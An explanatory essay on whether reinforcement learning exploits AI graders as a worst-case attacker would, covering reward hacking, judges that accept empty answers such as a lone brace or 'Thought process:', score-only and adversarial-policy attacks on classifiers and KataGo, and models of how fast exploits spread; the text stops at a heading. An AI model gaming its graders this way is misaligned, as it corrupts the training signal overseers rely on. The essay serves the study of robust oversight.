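# Objections that learned optimizers are weaker adversaries than worst-case attackers

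## Graders, learned optimizers and worst-case attackers

Developers train AI systems in part through reinforcement learning, which means scoring the systems' outputs and strengthening whatever scored well. Human readers are too slow and expensive to score every output, so most of the scoring is done by programs called graders. A grader can be a reward model (a neural network that learns to predict people's preferences), a language model instructed to act as a judge, or a suite of automatic tests. The system being scored is called the policy. AI safety researchers have long worried that training will find graders' mistakes much as a deliberate attacker would, and produce a policy that earns high scores without doing its task any better, which is called reward hacking. The objection is that training is a far weaker adversary than the attackers security researchers test their systems against.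 If so, a grader good enough for training may be much easier to build than an unbreakable one.

In a simple mathematical case, the policy answers a problem, a judge compares the answer with a reference solution, and the policy earns reward if the verdict is "correct". An exploit is an output that the grader scores higher than it deserves. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested seven language-model judges on 471 problems by submitting answers that contain no mathematics, including a lone opening brace and the words "Thought process:". One judge, a small model tuned for checking answers, accepted the brace on 63% of the problems and the two words on 61%, though its accuracy on ordinary answers was 0.979. Two of the seven judges were close to immune. One accepted each string on at most 0.4% of problems, and the other accepted essentially only one of the strings.

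Other exploits look normal. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained language models to answer short factual questions or to say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0 and an abstention 0.5. The judge had no answer key, and at its default setting it accepted 70–80% of the answers that the models gave before training, many of them wrong. A confident guess therefore scored higher on average than an abstention, and the models learned to answer everything. One of them ended up giving 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when the answer key was used for grading instead. The models didn't have to find an odd string to exploit the judge, because it already accepted wrong answers that they normally produced.

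### Two measures of robustness

Let s(x) be the score that a grader gives to an output x, and q(x) the output's true quality, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The size of the grader's error on x is the gap |s(x) − q(x)|. There are two natural ways to turn the gaps on single outputs into a figure for the grader as a whole:

- Worst-case gap: the maximum of |s(x) − q(x)| over every allowed x.
- On-policy gap: the average of |s(x) − q(x)| over the outputs of the current policy, with each output weighted by how often the policy produces it.

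A grader has worst-case robustness if the worst-case gap is small, and on-policy robustness if the on-policy gap is small. Suppose a judge gives 0.98 to every right answer and 0.02 to every ordinary wrong one, so its error on either is 0.02. It also gives the full score of 1 to a lone brace, whose correct score is 0. If the policy writes a brace once in 10,000 answers, the on-policy gap is 0.9999 × 0.02 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 0.0201. The worst-case gap is 1, the largest possible, so the judge has on-policy robustness but not worst-case robustness.

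If training then raises the share of braces to one half, and 40% of the remaining answers are still right, the on-policy gap rises to 0.51. The average score rises from about 0.40 to 0.70 and average true quality falls from 0.40 to 0.20, even though the judge hasn't changed. On-policy robustness therefore depends on both the grader and the policy, and a measurement of it holds only for the policy used in that measurement.

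The starting rate in this example is realistic. Lyu and colleagues drew 174,760 responses from their policy before any training, and 19 of them, or about one in 9,200, belonged to one of the 14 families of empty answer under study.

The two gaps also differ in how easy they are to measure. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) is a guide to testing defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. It points out that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate an average. Ordinary sampling can't establish the worst case, however many samples are drawn. If a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of showing any failure.

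For image classifiers, researchers keep the worst case within bounds by limiting how far an attacker may alter a natural image. A common definition, which Carlini and colleagues give, is

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max L(f(x′), y) ], with the maximum over all x′ for which D(x, x′) < ε.

The formula describes taking a natural image x with its correct label y, finding the altered image x′ within distance ε on which the classifier f has the greatest loss L, and averaging that loss over natural images. A text grader usually has no ε, because the policy may write any string up to the length limit. Worst-case robustness for a grader is therefore a stricter requirement than the one image researchers have spent more than a decade trying to meet.

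### The claim under dispute

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Gleave and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR AI set out the two parts of the claim that oversight needs this kind of robustness. They observe that most plans for making an AI system safe rely on other AI systems, which they call helpers, to train or check it.

The argument's first premise is that helpers are exploitable. Its proponents' best guess is that a moderately resourced adversary can exploit every current machine-learning system that solves a non-trivial task. For image classifiers, they cite a leading defence that guaranteed 77.8% accuracy against changes far too small for a person to see, while the best undefended classifier reached 91.0% on clean images. Their own experiments used KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. They trained an adversary with less than 14%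 of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. The KataGo result is more telling because the attacker was itself a product of training. However, that adversary could score only by beating KataGo, whereas a policy trained under a grader can also raise its score by doing the task well.

The other part is incentive, because when the helper's score is the training signal, exploiting the helper is part of the training objective. Gleave and colleagues think this explains why reward hacking is so common, and they rate the main approaches to alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend) on that basis.

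| Method | What the helper does | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Scores each output during training | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate between models | Helps people to judge work that they could not judge alone | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Supplies demonstrations to copy | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
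| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | Answers harder questions by consulting copies of itself, and the next model learns from the result | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Test or inspect the system without training it | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The researchers assigned the ratings by judgement, without measurement. The ratings follow incentive more closely than ability, since both high-risk methods combine high incentive with only medium ability. Imitation learning avoids most of the risk because a model that copies a fixed set of demonstrations gains nothing by fooling anyone, but its performance is limited to around human level.

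If oversight depends on worst-case robustness, the outlook in this analysis is poor. Gleave and colleagues gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that no one ever would. They counted it as solved if no one could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, which is a modest standard.

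Two years earlier, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues had drawn the practical conclusion in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) that a system encoding a proxy for human goals must become more robust to optimizers, "which is to say" more adversarially robust. The dispute is largely about whether to equate an optimizer with an adversary, as that phrase does.

Gleave and colleagues concede that in practice the "adversary" might be "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD". SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard procedure for training neural networks. It adjusts the network's weights in many small steps, each in the direction that improves the objective. The simplicity of the process is little reassurance on its own, since most methods for constructing adversarial examples are also simple optimization procedures. But as Gleave and colleagues acknowledge in a note to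 the same essay, those methods require gradients through the network under attack, which measure how each small change to the input would change the network's output. A training process that receives only scores from its grader doesn't have these gradients.

### The objection as an argument

Put as an argument, the objection runs as follows.

1. Oversight must withstand the optimizers that will in fact act on the grader, and no others.
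2. Those optimizers have no gradients through the grader, they get few queries and samples, and selection acts only on inputs that earn reward.
3. Worst-case robustness protects against an opponent with none of these limits.
4. Worst-case robustness therefore asks for more than oversight needs.

On this view, a grader needs to be accurate on the outputs it grades and to stay accurate as training changes those outputs.

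Security researchers will be uneasy with the starting point. Carlini and colleagues describe a threat model as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Their guiding principle, which cryptographers take from Auguste Kerckhoffs, is to assume that the adversary knows exactly how the defence works. A defence that withstands such an adversary will also withstand less informed ones, but the reverse does not hold. The principle makes sense when the defender has no say in who attacks. A developer who trains a policy, however, picks the training algorithm, fixes the number of samples, decides what information the grader returns, and can store every output for inspection. A narrower threat model is defensible in that case, provided that it describes the optimizer correctly. Even Hendrycks and colleagues accept that if outsiders can only query a system, developers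 may in practice be able to defend it against attackers with few queries or none.

The restriction to inputs that earn reward is there because training strengthens an output only after the policy has produced it and the grader has scored it well. A flaw in the grader that no output triggers has no effect on the policy, even if an attacker with the grader's code would easily spot it. Yue and Vance make the related point that a reward can only reinforce answers that the policy already gives. But the brace example shows that the answers the policy is likely to give change during training.

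Alex Turner reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*. He concedes that graders have flaws, and is 95% confident that some inputs score highly for reasons unrelated to what the grader should measure. An agent that aimed only for a high evaluation would search for those inputs, but Turner argues that developers need not build such an agent. He describes reward as a tool that shapes the policy's internal computations. On this view, a policy that training has shaped to produce diamonds may aim at diamonds and have no interest in how its plans are evaluated. Turner thinks the number of queries matters less than whether any part of the system is searching for the grader's errors.

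That possibility means the term "learned optimizer" has to be split in two. The training-time optimizer is the training process, which changes the policy's weights to raise the score. The run-time optimizer is the trained model when it searches for high-scoring outputs during a single task, with its weights fixed. The two can differ in every respect that a threat model covers.

NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, and says analysts study such attacks mainly to test systems against worst-case adversaries. A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge but may be able to submit queries and see the results. Gleave and colleagues call query access "gray box", while NIST uses that term for partial knowledge of the model or its data. The term "score access", meaning the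 ability to submit outputs and see only their scores, avoids this ambiguity.

| | Access to the grader | Budget | Reachable inputs | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case attacker | Full knowledge, including weights or code, and so gradients | Unlimited | Every allowed input | The largest possible error |
| Score-only attacker | Scores of submitted outputs | As many queries as the grader's owner permits | Any input that the attacker can construct | An error of the attacker's choice |
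| Training-time optimizer | Scores of the policy's own samples | Fixed by the training run; 76,800 samples in each run of Lyu and colleagues | Outputs that the current policy has a real chance of producing | A higher average score, by honest work or by exploits |
| Run-time optimizer | Whatever the task exposes, from a general idea of how graders work to the grader's code | From the model's own computation to a large computing cluster | Any output that the model can deliberately compose | Whatever training has instilled: the task, the score or something else |

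The budget column shows why the objection has some force. The 76,800 samples come from 300 training steps of 256 samples each. If a policy found a particular flaw in the grader once in a billion outputs, and that rate stayed fixed, such a run would have less than a 0.01% chance of finding it. A worst-case test would still fail the grader for that flaw. The run-time row supports the objection much less, because its limits depend on the task and the model, and at the upper end of each range they come close to those of the worst-case attacker.

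A limit on the optimizer helps the objection only if it lasts as AI systems become more capable, and some limits in the table are more likely to last than others. Developers can withhold a grader's gradients from training indefinitely, but a larger budget buys more samples. The set of reachable inputs depends on the policy, and a stronger model may readily write an output that its predecessor would not have produced in a billion attempts. Secrecy may also become less effective. Gleave and colleagues note that human researchers have carried out many attacks on systems they had never queried, and that far more capable AI systems might be even more inventive. Graders also improve with capability. Pre-training, for example, makes image classifiers harder to fool. Whether the objection holds for future systems therefore depends on how fast graders improve relative to the policies they score.

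## Optimizing against a grader without its gradients

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard white-box attack on an image classifier, works in small steps. At each step, the attacker computes how a slight change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error, shifts every pixel in the direction that increases the error, and trims the total change back to the permitted size. Reinforcement learning has no comparable information about the grader, which returns only a score. The first objection rests on this difference, but how much the difference protects the grader depends on what a model can learn from scores alone.

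### What reinforcement learning computes instead

For a fixed prompt, let π_θ(x) be the probability that a policy with weights θ produces the output x, and let s(x) be the grader's score. Training tries to raise the expected score,

J(θ) = Σₓ π_θ(x) s(x).

In the steps below, ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the policy's weights.

1. The score of a given output does not depend on the weights, so ∇J(θ) = Σₓ s(x) ∇π_θ(x).
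2. The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇log π_θ(x) = ∇π_θ(x) / π_θ(x), and hence ∇π_θ(x) = π_θ(x) ∇log π_θ(x). Substituting this turns the sum into an average over the policy's own samples: ∇J(θ) = E[ s(x) ∇log π_θ(x) ].
3. Probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights are, so E[ ∇log π_θ(x) ] = Σₓ ∇π_θ(x) = 0. Subtracting a constant b, called the baseline, from every score therefore leaves the average unchanged.

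The result is the policy-gradient identity:

∇J(θ) = E[ (s(x) − b) ∇log π_θ(x) ].

Moving the weights in the direction ∇log π_θ(x) makes the output x more likely. Developers can always compute this term because it depends only on their own policy. The baseline is usually an average of recent scores, so outputs that score above average become more likely and the rest become less likely. The grader contributes only the number s(x). The formula doesn't use the grader's gradient with respect to x, which need not exist, so the method works just as well with a pass/fail test suite as with a neural network.

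An exploit that earns reward on one prompt can also spread to others, because the same weights answer every prompt. Suppose the policy produces x on prompt p, and training takes a step of size η. To a first approximation, the log-probability of the same output on a different prompt p′ then changes by

η (s(x) − b) ∇log π_θ(x | p) · ∇log π_θ(x | p′).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, rewarding a lone brace on one mathematics problem also makes it more likely on the others. One of the judges that Lyu and colleagues tested accepted the brace on most problems, so a policy that learned from a few prompts to answer with a brace would be rewarded for it on most of the rest.

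### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker who wants the grader's own gradient can estimate it by nudging the input and watching the score. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give the estimator that many attacks use. Written for a score that the attacker wants to raise, it is

ĝ = (1/m) Σᵢ [ (s(x + μuᵢ) − s(x)) / μ ] uᵢ.

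Here u₁ to uₘ are random directions drawn from a normal distribution, and μ is a small step size. The attacker weights each direction by how much the score rose along it. One estimate takes m + 1 queries. On average, the estimate equals the gradient of a smoothed score, where each point's value is the average score over random nudges around it.

This is the policy-gradient identity in another form. Take a simple policy whose weights are the numbers in x and whose outputs are x + μu. The gradient of its log-probability is u/μ, so the identity gives E[ (s(x + μu) − b) u/μ ], with s(x) as the baseline b. Reinforcement learning therefore follows a gradient that depends on the grader, but it estimates that gradient from samples, averaged over the outputs the policy currently produces.

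The number of queries needed to estimate a gradient from scores grows with the number of dimensions. Suppose an output consists of 1,000 numbers and the score is linear, s(x) = c + w·x. A white-box attacker obtains all 1,000 entries of w from one gradient evaluation. An attacker who sees only scores needs 1,001 queries, one at the starting point and one after raising each number in turn. Fewer queries are not enough in general, because w and c together contain 1,001 unknowns. Using random directions is less efficient, since after 1,000 of them the estimate is typically at an angle of about 45 degrees to w.

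But an attacker rarely needs all of w. With m random directions, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and w is roughly √(m / (m + 1,001)). Ten directions, which require 11 queries, give a cosine of about 0.1, so a step along the estimate raises the score about a tenth as much as a step of the same length along the true gradient.

Prior knowledge reduces the number of queries needed much further. If the attacker knows that w is a combination of 20 known directions, they can recover it exactly with 21 queries. If they know the direction and are unsure only of its sign, two are enough. A language model's pre-training acts as similar prior knowledge, because it concentrates the policy's samples on plausible answers, which are a tiny part of the space of possible strings. This helps the search if the grader's errors are among plausible answers, but hinders it if they are among strings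 that no one would normally write.

Mathematical guarantees for this kind of search are much more pessimistic than these figures. Javeri and colleagues derive a bound in which the number of steps needed for a given guarantee grows with the cube of the number of dimensions, so doubling the dimensions multiplies the steps by eight. But the bound assumes little more than that the score never changes too abruptly, and it doesn't account for any structure an attacker could use.

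### Score-only attacks on image classifiers

Most measurements of how hard it is to optimize without gradients come from image classifiers, where the attacker wants a wrong label and may change each pixel only slightly. In 2018 Ilyas and colleagues attacked classifiers by estimating gradients from their scores. A 2019 successor improved the estimates by assuming that the gradient changes little from one step to the next and tends to be similar at neighbouring pixels. Square Attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds coloured squares at random instead of estimating gradients, and keeps only those that bring the classifier closer to an error.

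Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, compared Square Attack with their own method, RIBA. RIBA trains a small network, the critic, to predict how the classifier will respond to a change to the image, and follows the critic's gradient instead of the classifier's. For every query to the classifier, it updates the critic 40 times and the proposed change 120 times. Each attack was limited to 10,000 queries per image, and the query counts below cover successful attacks only.

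| Classifier and image set | Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |

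An input to Inception-v3 has 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 numbers, so measuring the full gradient once would take 268,204 queries. RIBA needed 239 on average to produce a wrong label. It searched over coarse patterns of 32 × 32 pixels, which reduced the number of dimensions to 3,072, and it stopped at the first wrong label, long before it could have estimated the gradient accurately. But it started over for every image. At 107 queries per image, the 9,498 CIFAR-10 images in the test required about a million queries. A policy that learns an exploit for one prompt and reuses it on others avoids much of that repetition.

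Images suit these attacks because pixel values vary almost continuously and a small change usually shifts the classifier's probabilities a little, so nearly every query is informative. Text changes by whole words, and its grader may return only a pass or a fail. Even for images, the score's sensitivity to small changes makes a large difference. When Krone and colleagues based the reward on plain probabilities instead of their logarithms, the average number of queries rose from 107 to 579.

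An attacker needs still more queries if it sees only the final label. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, report that the first attack of this type needed more than 100,000 queries per image on large datasets such as ImageNet, and that later ones needed between 10 and 1,000 times fewer. They also note that failed attempts can have consequences for the attacker. If someone attacked a social network's filter for forbidden images, the filter would flag about half of the queries, and the network might suspend the account after about 20 posts. A policy in training faces no such cutoff unless its developers add one. When the grader rejects an output, the policy receives a low score and training continues.

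Access to gradients may help an attacker little when a classifier is hard to fool. Krone and colleagues attacked a leading robust model on 100 CIFAR-10 images. PGD succeeded on 18% of them with 10,000 gradient steps, as did RIBA, which used no gradients and at most 10,000 queries. The sample is small, and PGD is not the strongest white-box attack available. Still, most of the protection in this test came from the model's robustness, which limited both attacks equally.

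Conversely, a model's gradients can be of little use to an attacker while its errors remain. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers with a policy-gradient objective, rewarding each correct label. Under PGD, one of these classifiers kept an accuracy of 56% on CIFAR-10, compared with 5% for the same network after ordinary training. Its gradients were small and kept changing direction, so PGD made little progress. Two attacks that didn't need the target's gradients were more effective. Under Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all, the two networks did about equally badly, at 11.96% and 11.6%. The reinforcement-trained network also fell to 8.29% on images designed to fool the ordinary one.

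Defenders can also corrupt the information in the scores. Javeri and colleagues built a wrapper that leaves the classifier's top label unchanged but alters the reported probabilities, so that an attacker who estimates a gradient from them moves in a wrong direction. On CIFAR-10, with at most 1,000 queries per image, the wrapper cut the success rate of one version of Square Attack from 99.38% to 30.71%. The researchers then defended an ImageNet classifier with the wrapper and tried two attacks designed to get around such defences. The better one succeeded on 30.12% of images, compared with 33.83% for ordinary Square Attack. An attack tailored to the wrapper might therefore do better than either.

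The wrapper would be difficult to use on a grader in any case. An ordinary user of a classifier mainly wants the label, so the owner can distort the probabilities without doing the user much harm. In training, the policy learns from the score itself, so distorting scores to mislead the search for exploits would also mislead the search for better answers.

### Adversarial policies in Go

The attacker that beat KataGo was also trained by reinforcement learning. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) let it submit any board position to KataGo's network and see the output, but it had no access to the weights and could not compute gradients through them. It used KataGo's predicted replies to plan its moves, which is still more information than a policy in training has, since that policy usually gets only a score after it has finished an answer.

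Training the first attacker took 20.4 days on one graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search, by tricking KataGo into passing too early. The researchers then blocked that trick and trained a second attacker, the one with the 97% win rate against superhuman KataGo. It gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the group. It still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Both attackers lose to human amateurs, so they had found weaknesses specific to KataGo rather than become strong players.

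The missing gradients did cause one serious difficulty. The attacker started with random weights, and a random player loses almost every game against a strong opponent, which leaves it little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against earlier, weaker versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger version each time it won often enough. A policy in training may have no such easier stages if its grader is equally strict from the beginning.

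Simulated robots had already shown a similar pattern. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Adam Gleave described attackers that trained for at most 20 million time steps and beat opponents that had trained for 500 million to 2 billion. One attacker, a goalkeeper, fell over and writhed on the ground, and the kicker then often failed to kick the ball. A goalkeeper that moved at random looked much the same but did not have this effect, so the attacker had learned something specific. Attacks seemed harder when the attacker had a simpler body with fewer joints, but those bodies were also more stable, which could explain the difference. If simpler bodies do make attacks harder, then extra dimensions give the attacker more ways to cause an error, even though they also make a gradient harder to estimate.

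Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, again with query access and no gradients. The first came from KataGo's own developers, who from December 2022 started a small share of its practice games from positions that contain the ring trap. The resulting networks no longer lost to the original attacker, but after further training with 8% of the computation spent on the defence, that attacker won 92% of games using only a slight variation of its old strategy. Another attacker found an unrelated trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. It beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games after training with 6% as much computation as that network, though it did less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

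For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo. The final KataGo reliably beat every attacker from the earlier rounds. The last attacker, which had used 26% as much computation as KataGo, still won 42% of games against it, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. A separate attacker, which had never played the intermediate versions, used less than 5% as much computation as KataGo and won 81% of games when KataGo examined fewer positions per move. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, but it also lost to ring attacks.

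The defences had some effect. Against the May 2024 network, the most recent tested, the best attacker won 56% of games at 65,536 positions per move, and deep search meant that attacking the nine-round version took more compute. But people can easily avoid the traps that remained, and attackers kept finding them with a fraction of the defender's compute. Each repair was also narrow, which is the worrying part for a grader. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had seen but lost to rings of a slightly different shape.

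The Go experiments were harsher than training under a grader because they left the attacker no honest way to earn reward and kept KataGo frozen while the attacker trained. Developers can update a grader during training.

### When the grader's gradient does reach the policy

The objection assumes that developers use reinforcement learning, or some other method that needs only scores. Some methods for fine-tuning image generators instead pass the gradient of the reward model directly to the generator. Suppose the generator turns random noise z into an image x = g_θ(z), and the reward model is a differentiable network. The chain rule then gives

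∇_θ s(g_θ(z)) = (∂g_θ(z)/∂θ)ᵀ ∇ₓ s(x).

The last factor, ∇ₓ s(x), is the grader's gradient, which does not appear in the policy-gradient identity. Image generators trained this way use that gradient by design, so the objection's premise is false for them. RIBA has the same structure, except that its gradient comes from the attacker's own critic instead of the target.

In the linear example, a single image would now reveal all 1,000 slopes. The generator also doesn't have to produce a flawed image by chance first, because the gradient at an ordinary image already points towards the change that would raise the score fastest, whether or not a person would consider it an improvement. PGD uses the same information to change one image at a time, but here it changes the generator, and so potentially every image the generator will make. The generator still has to produce the change through its weights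 and cannot set each pixel independently.

Language models are partly protected from optimization through a grader's gradients because text is discrete. A word cannot change by a tiny amount, so derivatives cannot pass through the step where the model samples its words unless developers replace that step with a smooth approximation. For image models, the protection depends on the training method. A developer can use the policy-gradient identity, which needs the reward model's scores but not its gradients, though the image model then learns less from each image.

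### Higher cost or no discovery

When a score is smooth and noiseless, lacking its gradients multiplies the computation needed for each step by at most about the number of dimensions. The attacks on ImageNet classifiers show that the increase can be far smaller in practice. A factor of this size matters when the number of samples is fixed, but it is much less of an obstacle if computation becomes cheaper or if the policy starts its search in a promising region.

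To prevent discovery altogether, the scores around the policy's current outputs must also contain no hint of the exploit. A random Go player facing full-strength KataGo is close to this situation, which is why Wang and colleagues needed to start with weaker opponents. The lone brace is probably another case, because small edits that each raise the score do not turn a worked solution into a brace. The policy has to produce the brace by chance before training can reinforce it. Even the judge's gradient at an ordinary answer might not point towards the brace, though an attacker with the judge's weights could test millions of short strings offline. The objection is therefore strongest for isolated exploits, where the outcome depends on how often the policy happens to produce one.

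## How many samples it takes to find an exploit

The second objection is that a policy won't learn to exploit many of a grader's flaws, because the outputs that trigger them are too rare to come up in training. Training can only reinforce outputs that the policy produces, and every run has a limited number of samples.

### The chance of a first hit

If each sample has probability p of being a given exploit, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in N samples is

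1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

For small p this is close to 1 − e⁻ᴺᵖ, so a 95% chance of a hit takes about 3/p samples.

| Rate of the exploit | 4,000 samples | 76,800 samples | 3.7 million samples | 1 billion samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 33% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.9% | 54% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
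| 1 in 1 million | 0.4% | 7.4% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.04% | 0.8% | 31% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0004% | 0.008% | 0.4% | 63% |

The first column matches a test that researchers ran before training, the next two match training runs described below, and the last is closer to public use. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), deployed language models process billions of queries each day.

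Sampling an exploit once is seldom enough to change the policy, because the grader also has to accept the output, and one rewarded sample moves the weights only slightly. The effect on training depends on how quickly rewarded exploits accumulate.

### Exposure and the first exploit

The expected number of rewarded exploits per training step is called the exposure:

exposure = samples per step × propensity × false-positive rate.

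Propensity is the probability that a sample from the policy contains the exploit, and the false-positive rate is the share of those samples that the grader accepts. If 2.13% of a policy's answers cite "advanced algorithms" as the reason they are correct, and the grader accepts 61% of those answers, a step of 256 samples yields 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or about 3.3, rewarded exploits on average.

Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure, measured before training, predicts which of a judge's flaws a policy will exploit first. Their policy was an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, and they studied 14 patterns of empty answer. Because the model almost never produced these patterns unprompted, they planted them by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of the answers with exploit strings. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and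 they rotated the shares across three versions of the policy so that every pattern had each share once.

The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges. Thirty-three runs started from the planted policies and three from a control policy with no exploit strings in its fine-tuning data. Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 test problems twice. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks.

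The policy found an exploit in 12 of the 36 runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of the 12 runs and the highest propensity in only two. In five runs it ranked first on neither factor, so it could be identified only from their product.

Exposure has a smaller lead when the task is to tell exploited patterns from unexploited ones in general. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, a randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher exposure than a randomly chosen unexploited one 97.4% of the time. The corresponding figure for the false-positive rate alone was 93.7%, partly because many patterns never fooled the judge. For a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers, it was 37.9%, which is worse than chance.

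Six more runs separated the two factors more cleanly. The researchers planted only two patterns in each policy, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that one pattern was more common and the other was more acceptable to the judge. They ran each pair twice, and the table gives the first run of each.

| Planted pattern | Share of outputs before training | Share the judge accepts | Exposure | Exploited from |
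|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1: appeal to "advanced algorithms" | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Step 60 |
| Pair 1: claim of a proof, without the proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | Never |
| Pair 2: lone brace | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Step 40 |
| Pair 2: "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | Step 50 |
| Pair 3: claim of a proof, without the proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Step 60 |
| Pair 3: fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Never |

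The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs. But in three of the four runs with the first two pairs, the other pattern later overtook it and had replaced it by step 300. Once one exploit fills most of the policy's answers, the average reward is close to that exploit's acceptance rate, so only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can still become more common. One pattern that took over had started with an exposure of 0.89, although no pattern that started below 1.92 was exploited in the main experiment. A low starting exposure is therefore weak evidence that a pattern will stay unexploited once another exploit is that common.

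The 12-out-of-12 result also rests on narrow evidence. The 12 runs began from only three fine-tuned policies, all versions of the same small model, which trained for 300 steps on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The detectors recognise 14 known patterns, and a larger policy might find others. Planting also made several exploits easy to find, so the runs are good evidence about which exploit becomes dominant but provide little about how often a policy would find exploits without planting.

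### The limit at natural rates

The best evidence for the objection is that the same model gave only 19 empty answers in 174,760 responses before anyone planted them. At that rate, a step of 256 samples contains about 0.028 empty answers on average (256 × 19 / 174,760). Even if a judge accepted every one, the exposure would be about 70 times lower than that of any pattern that was exploited first.

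When Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepted every answer without a boxed result, the policy began to exploit it after about 300 accepted samples. With 300 as a rough target, a policy that collects 0.028 accepted samples per step would need about 10,800 steps if that rate held, while an actual run lasts 300 steps. Consistent with this estimate, none of the three control runs led to exploitation. In another unplanted run, against one of the most easily fooled judges, the policy produced five outputs of the relevant kind in 76,800 samples and never exploited the judge.

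With a batch 100 times larger, each step would contain about 2.8 such outputs, and the policy would need only about 108 steps to collect 300. Both calculations come to about 2.8 million samples, and both assume that the rate stays fixed, that the judge accepts everything, and that 300 rewards are enough at any batch size.

### Growth once rewards begin

The rate does not stay fixed, because each rewarded exploit makes the next one more likely. A simplified policy shows how this works. Suppose the policy chooses from a fixed list of outputs and has a separate adjustable weight for each. By the policy-gradient identity, an average step then raises the log-probability of a rare exploit by roughly kp. Here p is the exploit's current probability, and k is the step size times the margin by which the exploit's average score exceeds the baseline. This gives dp/dt = kp², and hence

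p(t) = p₀ / (1 − kp₀t),

where p₀ is the starting rate. The rate doubles after 1/(2kp₀) steps and grows explosively as t approaches 1/(kp₀). An exploit that starts 70 times rarer takes 70 times as long to get there.

The number of rewarded exploits needed to double the rate from its starting value p₀ does not depend on p₀. With N samples per step and a false-positive rate f, that number is Nf(ln 2)/k.

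The results fit this pattern fairly well, although a real network is more complicated because a reward for one output also affects similar ones. Lyu and colleagues found that the step at which exploitation began was almost exactly inversely proportional to exposure. In the main runs, each exploited pattern had received between 234 and 804 rewards by that step.

Growth therefore shortens the estimate of 10,800 steps, but not dramatically. The winning patterns collected rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times their initial exposure in the main runs, and at 2.1 to 3.4 times in the two-pattern runs. If natural exploits sped up by the same factors, the wait would fall to between 3,200 and 9,000 steps. A very rare exploit stays rare for most of that time, and a run that ends while it is still rare will show no sign of it.

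### Larger training runs

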